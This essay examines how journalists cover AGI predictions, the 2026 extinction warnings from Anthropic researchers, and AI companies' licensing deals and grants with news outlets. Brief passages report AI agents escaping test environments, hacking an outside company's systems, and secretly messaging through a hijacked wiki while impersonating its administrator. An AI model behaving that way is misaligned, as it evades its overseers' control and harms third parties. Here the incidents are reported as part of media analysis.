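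Nielsen makes a similar charge with better evidence. His 2024 essay opens with David Reid, a professor of AI who gave media reporting on the subject about two out of ten, and ends by largely agreeing with Timnit Gebru, who complained that news organisations hype AI whenever it is in fashion without looking in their own archives. Nielsen relies mainly on the British source count and the review of 30 studies. This evidence is quantitative, but it covers sources and tone, so it makes his charge plausible but doesn't prove it.

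Nielsen also considers the opposite complaint. Technologists have told him privately that journalists are relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, and the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton once called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Nielsen accepts that such articles exist but thinks the research shows they aren't typical. He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented journalists emphasising extinction risks over present problems such as discrimination. Such reporting is negative about AI, but the reporter may still be trusting the industry's account of what it can do.

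### Missing the story

Shakeel Hashim argued in *The media reckons with AGI* (December 2024) that most journalists are too dismissive of the subject, greeting it with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and regarding it as a marketing stunt. Hashim was grants director at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he had a stake in newsrooms wanting more such reporting. He mentions the grants in the article.

Hashim's argument doesn't depend on AGI being likely. He said that people at AI companies sincerely expected to build it soon, and that some scientists outside the companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought they might be right. If they were, the consequences for work, war and democracy would be enormous. Almost everyone thinking seriously about this worked for an AI company, he said, and he thought the public should have a say before the companies decided everything themselves.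 He asked newsrooms to stop treating AGI as a stunt, to spend more on covering AI, and to investigate how the police and the military would use such systems and whether governments were doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Hashim compares AGI to climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet, and for decades afterwards journalists gave too much space to people who denied it. The comparison is a good warning about delay, but a weaker guide to whom reporters should believe. Independent scientists raised the alarm about climate change while the companies with most to lose played it down, so reporters could trust the experts and distrust the industry. But many of the people forecasting the earliest dates for AGI run companies that benefit from the forecast, and experts disagree about AGI far more than climate scientists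 disagree about warming.

Some insiders' predictions of when AGI would arrive have already proved wrong. Hashim reported that many people at AI companies expected it within two years, which would be about now, and Legg still puts it in the future. This doesn't weaken Hashim's main argument much, since a newsroom that began preparing in 2024 for something that arrives in 2028 would be no worse off for starting early.

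The claim about "most journalists" is the weak point, because Hashim gives no count. The closest thing to a count is the study of three American newspapers in 2021 and 2022, in which the few writers who mentioned AGI tended to call it unrealistic, but those were a handful of articles from before ChatGPT.

Other writers soon made similar complaints. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, accused sceptics of focusing on AI's weakest abilities while its builders extended its strongest ones, and the statistician Nate Silver wrote that the American left was "totally out to lunch" on AI. Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, tried to work out whom they were answering. Newton had named Gary Marcus, then admitted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake. Silver seemed to be replying to two tweets. Read concluded that their real target was a dismissive mood on social media,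 which does little to show that newspapers were dismissive.

An article can be both too trusting and too dismissive if it repeats a claim without taking it seriously. Suppose a newspaper prints 300 words on a chief executive's forecast of AGI by 2028 and doesn't follow up. Bode would object that the reporter never tested the forecast. Hashim would object that a reporter who thought the forecast had even a modest chance of coming true would have asked what schools, courts or the tax office should do.

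### Klein and Roose tell readers that AGI is near

Three months after Hashim's article, two New York Times columnists did roughly what he had asked for. Ezra Klein told his audience that AGI was probably two to three years away, and soon afterwards Kevin Roose warned that journalists and institutions were underestimating it.

Klein's main reason was that people in AI companies and in government kept telling him so. He had also asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, about the tension between James Madison's constitutional system and today's highly polarised national parties. Within minutes it produced a report he thought at least as good as the median report that teams he had worked with could write in days. He thought the United States was unprepared for AGI, partly because nobody knew what it would do to jobs or to war.

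Marcus recalls in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that two years earlier Klein had found much of what chatbots wrote "surprisingly hollow". Klein changed his mind partly because he had used a better tool, so he wasn't only repeating his sources. But one good report on a well-documented subject shows what AI could do in March 2025 and offers little evidence of when it will be able to do everything else. Read cites Arvind Narayanan's warning that people were falling for the authoritative look of these reports and underestimating how hard it is to check a ten-page paper.

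Roose wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Read picked out some of his more casual remarks, which were more about Roose's social circle than about AI. Roose had said that people at parties had twice in one month asked him whether he was "feeling the AGI", and that he faced a "social penalty" for taking it seriously.

Read accepted much of the case. He thought AI had become clearly more reliable since 2022, that many people with no stake in it now found it useful, and that dismissing it entirely was smug. He objected mainly to the term "AGI", which he wanted journalists to drop because people used it for anything from an apocalypse to a somewhat better chatbot. The Information reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft even tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

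Read told CJR that the term also favoured Altman. Under the contract as it then stood, OpenAI could end its relationship with Microsoft once its board declared that it had achieved AGI, so Altman benefited when the press treated AGI as real and close. Read also objected that the word turns a gradual process into a single event that everyone must wait and prepare for. Employers were already deciding whether to replace people with AI, and he thought journalists still had some influence over those decisions.

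He is right about the confusion, but dropping the word wouldn't remove it. Altman will keep predicting AGI whether or not reporters like the term, and they can't report his prediction without using it. Printing Legg's test for minimal AGI gives readers something they can check, which is more useful than avoiding the subject.

Marcus objected that Klein had assumed AGI was imminent and gone straight on to policy. He accepted the term and thought Buchanan's definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, was reasonable. Klein left out, among other things, the delays to OpenAI's next large model, the mixed reviews when it came out as GPT-4.5, comments from industry leaders that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, and ten years of broken promises about driverless cars. Marcus thought the assumption mattered because export controls on chips and vast spending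 on data centres also rested on it.

His own timeline was much longer because, he said, AI still lacked four abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, including reasoning reliably about abstractions and keeping track of individual things without making facts up. He thought developers were very unlikely to solve all four problems within three years after failing for 25, and put the chance of AGI in those three years at almost zero.

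Klein and Roose have been more accurate about AI's progress than their critics. Marcus wrote that AI would not replace the best humans within a few years, and Read thought evidence of a slowdown was growing. Progress has not slowed, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Klein's timeline of two to three years runs until March 2028, so it is too early to judge.

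On the journalism, Marcus has the stronger case. Klein could have mentioned the main counter-evidence in a minute or two of a long podcast and still told listeners that he found it unconvincing. That he may prove right about the date doesn't excuse leaving it out, because his listeners had no way to know this at the time. (Marcus made a slip of his own. He praised Buchanan for expressing humility about when AGI would arrive, and Klein emailed to say that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do. Marcus added a note conceding that Klein may well be right.)

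Each side also thought the other was dominant. Roose felt outnumbered by sceptics, but Read pointed out that the most prominent technology columnists at the largest papers were not sceptics. When the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that leaders were failing to consider AGI a near-term possibility, Marcus replied with a list of people in or close to government who already expected it. They were probably all describing their own surroundings accurately, since someone who spends the day on social media meets far more hostility to AI than someone who interviews officials.

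### Knowing more and being easier to reach

Klein's reliance on insiders can be defended because they know things that nobody else does. They have used their company's unreleased models, and they know what it plans to build and how its last experiments went. Reporters also go to insiders because they answer quickly and speak well, as the British technology journalists admitted in interviews. Both reasons lead reporters to the same people, so counting sources doesn't show why reporters chose them.

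A reporter's questions are a better clue. A reporter who wants inside knowledge will ask what the unreleased model can do, how often it fails, and what result would make the company move its date, while one who wants a quotation will ask when AGI is coming. An insider can answer that too, but no one has built AGI, so experience building today's models is only a partial guide. Read goes further, arguing that insiders have been whispering about AGI's arrival for years and have lost their credibility on timelines.

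It also matters whether the insiders reached their views separately. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an insider is twice as likely to say "it's about to happen" if it is true as if it is false. Hearing one insider say so doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If five insiders reached that view independently, the odds double five times:

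1 × 2⁵ : 9 = 32 : 9, or about 78%

But if the other four had heard it from the first, the listener should stay at 18%. Klein was impressed that both companies and government were telling him the same thing. Marcus argues that the companies had persuaded officials who weren't technical experts, in which case Klein was hearing one opinion twice. Klein could have tested this by asking the officials what they had seen for themselves.

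If Read is right that insiders say the same thing every year, even a single statement from them should count for less, because a person who would say "it's about to happen" whether or not it was true gives the listener no information.

Insiders are better sources on what their colleagues believe and what their employers are doing. This distinction became important in September 2026, when two insiders said publicly that AI might kill everyone.

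### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes the main posts. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said the people developing AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be responsible. He thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

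Evan Hubinger, a lead on alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about future systems that help build their successors.

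Both men's warnings were also timeline claims, because both assumed that superintelligence could arrive within the period they named. Hubinger's ten-year period runs to September 2036, while the other man's ends with this decade, in about four years.

Much of the coverage led with Hubinger's number. Three outlets covered it the next day: Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), the local news site SFist in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), and CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Their headlines and summaries included different parts of what he had written.

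| | Chance | Time limit | Says current risk is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger on X | More than 10% | Next decade | Yes |
| Fox Business (McGreevy) | Over 10% | Next decade | No |
| CBS News | More than 10% | None | No |
| SFist (Maxwell) | 10% | 10 years | Yes |

Maxwell dropped "more than" but was the only one of the three to tell readers at the top that Hubinger thought today's models posed little risk. Fox Business also gave its page a second title, shown in browser tabs, in which a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the risk is above 10%, and "admits", like "reveals", presents one man's estimate as fact.

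CBS reported a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Strictly, that is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will, since AI may be able to kill everyone and never do so. Hubinger's post was unclear about which he meant, and a reporter could have asked him.

### What the critics wanted reporters to ask

The most useful criticism of the coverage comes from the science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, an article for the British magazine The New World. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blames journalists for being unable to handle the pair's claims. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause human extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked an outside company's systems during a test. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was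 all he had, because anyone who read the news could have given the same answer. Ball also complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

Forecasters regularly put numbers on events that have never happened, and some have good records, so Ball is too strict in saying the number came "out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". But nobody will be able to score this forecast. If humanity is still here in 2036, that is the outcome Hubinger thought most likely, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to check.

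Reporters could have asked Hubinger to split the estimate into steps. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it then pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and a 40% chance that this leads to extinction:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%

These figures are invented, but with real ones readers could see where they disagree. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away would reject the first figure and might accept the rest. The early steps also have dates soon enough that people will still be around to check them.

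Ball also objects to reports that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", a phrase that made the model sound like a criminal acting alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. "Company fails to secure its test" would also have been a fair headline, and it would have put the responsibility on people.

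In the Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) makes the same objection to the word but is much more worried about the incidents. Moody counts three major cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and taking unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and imitated its administrator with a nearly identical username that contained a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. Reporters can therefore avoid the language of science fiction and still treat such incidents as serious.

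*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) is angrier and less accurate. Bode writes that the press falsely told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, and describes Coxon's main concern as the false belief that software has become sentient. None of the Coxon posts that TechSpot quotes mentions sentience. He was worried about systems that outperform people and improve themselves, neither of which requires sentience.

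Bode also dismisses Coxon as someone who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". Coxon had been there for even less time. TechSpot reports that he moved there in July 2026, which makes it about ten weeks at most, and Tenbarge (2026), in the sceptical newsletter *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, gives about six weeks, or a few months at most. But Bode leaves out the previous three years, which Coxon spent at OpenAI. That experience makes him a reasonable witness to how staff at both companies talk about risk, though not an authority on the probability of extinction.

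Some of Bode's criticism is fair. He reports that The New York Times presented Coxon to listeners as part of a "rebellion" that would "change everything", which was a large claim to make only days after one resignation. His complaint that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted is much weaker, since readers would have learned nothing about AI from the answer.

Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (The Irish Times, 2026) found that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones writes that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. Like Ball and Bode, Jones argues from impressions and examples. A researcher could easily test the complaint by taking a random sample of that month's reports on Hubinger's estimate and recording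 how many gave the number's source, quoted someone who disputed it, or mentioned that Hubinger thought the current risk was low.

Jones also says there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That was no longer true by October 2026, when AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. But writing code under human direction is well short of the runaway process Hubinger fears, and a reporter could have explained the difference in two sentences.

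The coverage reached people who had once ignored the subject. In January 2025 Silver complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI only once, in passing. In September 2026, according to Ball, Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you'd have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts were warning of extinction. Ball thinks Sanders was deferring to the experts instead of asking what they knew. Klein's critics had said something similar about Klein.

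### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many critics went further and called the warnings a form of promotion. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Three weeks later, Fortune published Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), which makes the milder claim that the warnings "can double as" a pitch for the technology's power.

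This is usually called "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021. Vinsel was mainly writing about critics outside the companies who took the industry's boasts about its own power and turned them into warnings. A professor who warns that an app controls people's minds, for example, is repeating the company's sales pitch. Jones uses the word for companies that deliberately criticise themselves to look powerful. Evidence that outside critics mistakenly repeat the industry's boasts doesn't show that executives are running a campaign, or vice versa.

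Many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell, which counts against the idea that they are mainly a campaign. Hinton has left Google, and Bengio is an academic. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI existed. This is also a problem for another article by Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), which Prospect magazine introduced by claiming that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. The industry has certainly spread that story, but it didn't invent it. People outside the companies can have other stakes, such as a reputation or a campaign that needs donations, so reporters should ask about those too.

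Another test is whether a warning harms the speaker or the company. Coxon gave up his job, although Bode says he had already made a small fortune. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous future product. A company might advertise its technology as so powerful that only a careful company should build it, but it would be unlikely to add that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe.

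The executives' warnings are harder to judge. Lennard (2026) reported in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that within a week of Coxon's resignation, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Calling for everyone to slow down carries little risk for a company, because its rivals would have to slow down too. It may even help the company if the resulting rules are expensive for newcomers to follow, and Jones suspects this is a tactic. A company takes a real risk if it delays its own model while its rivals carry on, and reporters can find out whether it has delayed.

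Jacobin wrote that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business". Two days earlier, Lennard had noted that AI stocks were falling during the latest round of warnings. Neither observation is strong evidence of how the warnings affect business, because share prices move for many reasons, a few days is too short a period to judge, and Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public.

There is good evidence against the claim that all such warnings are cynical, and several of the critics don't make that claim. Vinsel could still be right about the warnings' effect, because a sincere warning from an independent scientist may persuade investors that AI is worth a fortune just as well as a cynical one from a chief executive. To find out, researchers would have to study how investors and readers respond to the warnings.

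The theory can also become circular if predictions of a golden age and of disaster both count as selling AI, as they do in some close readings of executives' essays. Critics who use the argument should say what a non-promotional warning would look like. A sales pitch can also be true, so even if Amodei's motives were purely commercial, a reporter would still need to find out whether the danger was real.

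Lennard avoids these difficulties by setting motives aside. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But a resignation set off this round of warnings, and nobody has shown that the executives arranged it.

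Researchers could measure whether the warnings pushed other stories out of the news. Lennard's examples of growing public concern come from articles that The New York Times and The Guardian published in the two weeks before hers, so newspapers were covering these concerns when Coxon resigned. But all of those articles had appeared by the day he posted, so they don't show whether the coverage continued. A count of stories about data centres, schools and jobs in the same newspapers before and after 8 September would show whether editors had dropped them to make room for the warnings.

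## Business records and journalists' accounts of why coverage takes this form

Journalists who cover AI mostly describe ordinary causes, such as too many announcements, too few specialists and no time to return to old stories, while press critics tend to blame credulous reporters or scheming executives. Many news organizations also take money from AI companies, sue them, or do both, and a charity with donors who worry about AI's dangers pays some reporters' salaries. Company statements and press reports give the dates of many of these ties and some of the sums, but there is hardly any evidence of how the money affects the articles.

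### The rush of announcements

For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists in 2024. They usually wrote about AI in response to an event, such as a summit, product launch, fraud or new regulation, and rarely as a subject in its own right. Only two of them had technology as their main beat, so the interviews mostly show how generalists approach the topic.

One of them described hearing experts at a forum disagree about how close AI was to human thinking. The journalist couldn't tell who was right, and said that in such cases the newsroom might leave some views out, especially "overly radical" ones. This is a sensible precaution against misinformation, but a reader of a story about AGI needs to know that experts disagree. (Some interviewees also leaned towards good news because the Chinese state promotes AI, so their accounts are a poor guide to newsrooms elsewhere.)

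American journalists describe a similar rush. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that newsrooms can't keep up with the releases, and that being even a day late can hurt a story. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic also blamed social media, where journalists see everyone in their feed discussing something and assume the whole world is discussing it too. But he thought reporters had to ask about executives' claims that their products would put most people out of work.

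Readers want to hear about a new model the day it is released, so the need to publish quickly is a good explanation for thin reports on it. It is a weaker excuse for thin reports on AGI predictions, because a forecast for 2028 will be just as interesting tomorrow. A reporter who skips the checks on a forecast is therefore hurrying to keep up with other outlets.

### Too few specialists

In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Cade Metz says he was "essentially the only reporter" covering this technology at The New York Times when ChatGPT came out. An earlier study by Nguyen and Hekman, which Ryazanov and colleagues cite, found that a few "AI alpha journalists" produced much of the coverage. Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in the study, which came from four British and American outlets over 11 years.

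*The Case for Journalism on AI*, by a staff member at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, estimates that only about 20 reporters worldwide cover AI full-time and 100 cover it part-time. Tarbell trains such reporters, so it has an interest in the shortage. The part-time figure must be far too low now that, as Metz says, AI is part of everyone's beat.

Three mistakes show what kind of knowledge reporters lacked. All three appear in a 2024 radio report by Loewinger, in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*:

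- CBS's 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google program had picked up Bengali without any training in it. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that, according to Google's own documents, the training data included Bengali.
- Television news repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. OpenAI had compared it with people who sat the exam in February, when more candidates fail. About a year later, a researcher at MIT published a comparison with a stronger group that put it at the 48th percentile.
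- Reporters wrote about Devin, an "AI software engineer" that the public couldn't yet try, on the strength of its maker's videos. Carl Brown, a programmer, repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes. The timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours.

Only Brown's test required technical skill. A reporter could have caught the other two mistakes by reading a public document or asking "top 10% of whom?" Checking AGI predictions does not require technical skill either, since anyone can look up what an executive forecast last time. A lack of technical knowledge is therefore a better explanation for errors about a product's abilities than for reporters' failure to check predicted dates.

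Readers also learn little about the future when a reporter checks a demonstration. Devin was slow in 2024, but two years later another AI tool was writing most of Anthropic's code. The journalist Julia Angwin, who described the Devin case to Loewinger, thinks reporters should assess the present and the recent past and not "call the future". But in the same interview she mentioned a remark by Meta's Yann LeCun that AI would take years to get as smart as cats, and called it "perfect". LeCun's remark was also a prediction from an AI company employee, and Angwin did not check it, just as other reporters had not checked Devin.

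### Access to executives

Critics often say that reporters go easy on executives because they fear losing interviews. The journalists who spoke to The Objective disagreed about how close to get to the companies they cover. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for The Atlantic, wants more reporters to live in San Francisco, near the companies, and to accept that founders usually believe what they say. Metz recommends travelling to places where people see the technology differently. Ed Zitron, who also works in PR, thinks the companies have every incentive to mislead reporters and that journalists shouldn't befriend them.

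Sun may be right that Amodei means what he says, but her own example shows that a sincere forecast can still be misreported. She said he believes that "50% of white collar jobs are going to disappear by 2030". His forecast was only that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Her version covers many more jobs and turns a possibility into a certainty.

None of the people in the article describes an AI company cutting off a reporter, and a documented case is hard to find. There is also some evidence against the theory, since Fortune got its exclusive interview with Altman five months after its headline about "regulatory nihilism". But a famous magazine has more bargaining power than a newsletter writer. Fear of losing access could also affect coverage without any company doing anything, if reporters drop hard questions beforehand, and this would leave no record.

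### Why so few reporters go back

Porto thinks AI coverage mainly lacks follow-up. Reporters cover the launch, but few return to check whether the product worked or anyone adopted it, because they have moved on to the next launch. A launch also comes with a press release and someone to interview, while nobody issues a press release when a prediction fails. Peer review can also slow corrections, as it did for the paper on the bar exam claim.

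Predictions with dates should be easier to follow up, since an editor can put the dates in a calendar. For example, Altman's date for AGI and the deadline for Amodei's latest forecast about software engineers will both have passed by the end of January 2027.

### Companies as publishers

Frontier AI companies also reach the public without going through reporters, using essays, posts and podcasts. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology and business talk show that streams for three hours a day. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026) told OpenAI's staff that the show was one of the places where the conversation about AI was really happening. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us".

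OpenAI promised the tech talk show TBPN editorial independence, but the arrangements make that promise hard to rely on. The hosts now report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* reported that TBPN's staff would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and that the show would wind down its advertising business. The show will then presumably depend on OpenAI for most of its money.

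A company's own programme can still be informative. On DeepMind's podcast, Legg explained what he meant by AGI in far more detail than a short news article could. But reporters who quote such a programme can't question the speaker, and they may forget to tell readers that the company produced it.

### Licences, lawsuits and grants

AI companies pay publishers for the right to train models on their articles or to show those articles in chatbot answers. OpenAI signed its first such deal with a news organisation, the Associated Press, in July 2023. By April 2026, there were about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and owners of all kinds of content, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

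News organisations signed several more AI licensing deals that autumn. In October, *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* (Katz, 2026) reported that CNN would let Google's AI train on its content for a fee. In November, Anthropic paid a news publisher, again the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). At the end of that month, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year licence between the two companies.

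Publishers rarely disclose the sums. Most of the figures below come from CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The figure for legal costs comes from O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

| Date | Who pays | For what | Reported sum | Source |
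|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Grant to the American Journalism Project, which funds local news | $5m, plus up to $5m in credits | CJR |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Licence from News Corp | $250m over five years, in cash and credits | CJR |
| 2026 | Meta | Licence from News Corp | Up to $50m a year | Tobitt |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Renewed grant to the American Journalism Project | $5m, plus $3m in credits, over two years | Axios |
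| By July 2026 | The New York Times | Lawsuits against AI companies | More than $28m | O'Brien and Noveck |

Credits pay for the use of OpenAI's own software. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, could be receiving up to $100 million a year from two frontier AI companies, so it has an interest in both being able to keep paying.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI argues that training on published text is "fair use", which American copyright law allows. In July 2026 the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the judge to penalise it. OpenAI called the accusation "blatantly false". *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that both sides had since asked for a ruling without a trial, and that in November the judge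 accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The judge had not yet ruled.

The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI could push its coverage of AGI in either direction. The Times resents OpenAI's conduct, but its case depends on chatbots being good enough to compete with its journalism, so it gains nothing by calling them useless. Two of its columnists, Klein and Roose, told readers in 2025 that AGI was near while the lawsuit was under way. The Times also licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025, according to a reference in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), so it isn't hostile to every AI company.

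OpenAI's grants reach much smaller newsrooms. The American Journalism Project distributed money from the first grant to 31 local news organisations. Tom Rubin, who oversees OpenAI's dealings with publishers, told Axios that the company sees its local news deals as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. Under one such deal, OpenAI is paying for Axios itself to open newsrooms in four cities, including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios disclosed this at the end of its article on the renewed grant and mentioned the lawsuits, but quoted only Rubin and the head of the organisation that received the money.

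### The dispute over Tarbell

The Tarbell Center, founded in 2022, gives grants for AI reporting and runs a fellowship that places early-career journalists in major newsrooms. Its fundraising profile, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes the fellowship as a 12-month programme. Fellows have worked at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News.

Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up to give away their fortune. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, notes that Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic. Philanthropy and industry are therefore not wholly separate sources of money.

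In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that donors have no say over fellows' work and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the story instead of answering it. Tani found that the fellows work under their host newsrooms' editors and have written stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as some positive ones. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a view on the subject. (His own employer, Semafor, has ties to both camps. It briefly had a Tarbell fellow, and in 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's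 main backer, announced a partnership with it.)

OpenAI's complaint was fair on one point, that NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story helped to fund the reporter's salary. By the same standard, The City, a New York news site, should have told readers about its OpenAI money. The site used ChatGPT to map the neighbourhoods in 2,750 of its articles, but CJR noted that it didn't mention its grant from the programme OpenAI funds in the resulting article.

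A licence usually involves far more money than a fellowship, and the money comes from a company that the newsroom covers. A fellowship is more directly tied to the reporting, because it pays the person who writes the stories. Both kinds of funder can get what they want without influencing what the stories say. Tarbell's donors get more reporting on advanced AI by paying for reporters, and OpenAI gets more newsrooms to use its tools by covering the cost.

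### How to find out whether money changes coverage

CJR asked in 2024 whether the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI would affect its reporting on the company, but had no answer. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) interviewed 34 people from news and technology about the relationship between the two industries. Interviewees' views of licensing ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money", but the researchers didn't measure coverage. No known study has measured how AI deals affect it.

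There are only scattered counterexamples. Writers at The Atlantic and Vox publicly criticised their employers' deals with OpenAI, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*, and one called his employer's deal a "devil's bargain". Time had a licensing deal with OpenAI when it reported on the death of Adam Raine. These cases show that a deal doesn't silence everyone, but not whether other writers became more careful.

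Research on media owners offers a starting point. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) tested whether news sites with the same owners report in a similar tone, using up to 1,346 sites and two periods, 2019–2020 and 2022–2023. A study of AI deals could also compare periods, but would need outlets without a deal as a comparison:

effect of the deal = (change at outlets with a deal) − (change at similar outlets without one)

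Suppose outlets that sign deals quote an independent source in 50% of their reports on AGI predictions beforehand and 40% afterwards. At similar outlets without deals, the share falls from 48% to 44% over the same months. The estimated effect is

(40 − 50) − (44 − 48) = −6 points

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the outlets, such as a busy season of product launches. Researchers should assess every article the same way, measuring its tone and noting whether the reporter defined AGI and gave the speaker's stake and record. The coders shouldn't know which outlets had deals.

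Simply comparing outlets with and without deals would be misleading. The Wall Street Journal was more favourable to AI than The New York Times in 2021 and 2022, well before the Journal's owner signed with OpenAI or the Times sued, so anyone comparing the two newspapers today might attribute an older difference to the deal. Researchers would therefore need several measurements before each deal to check that coverage in the two groups was changing in the same way. They should also exclude the months of negotiation, when a publisher may already be trying to please its future partner.

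Suitable comparison outlets are hard to find. The Times is a poor choice because it is suing OpenAI. Jaźwińska, a Tow Center researcher, points out that most publishers can afford neither a lawsuit nor a formal deal, so the outlets without either tend to be small. Large outlets without either are becoming scarce. When OpenAI announced its Axios deal, it already counted nearly 20 media partners with more than 160 outlets.

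Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how the same outlet covers different companies. Anthropic paid no news publisher until November 2026, so they could check whether News Corp's newspapers became gentler towards OpenAI than towards Anthropic after May 2024. A general change in the newspapers' attitude to AI would affect coverage of both companies and cancel out in the comparison, but the effect of a scandal at one company would not.

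The study would also have to be large. Estimating a single percentage to within five points takes about 385 reports. This design combines four percentages, each with its own error, and needs about

4 × 385 = 1,540 reports in each of the four groups

or more than 6,000 in total. There may not be that many reports on AGI predictions, in which case researchers could code all stories about frontier AI companies. They would need many outlets too, because articles from one newsroom tend to resemble each other.

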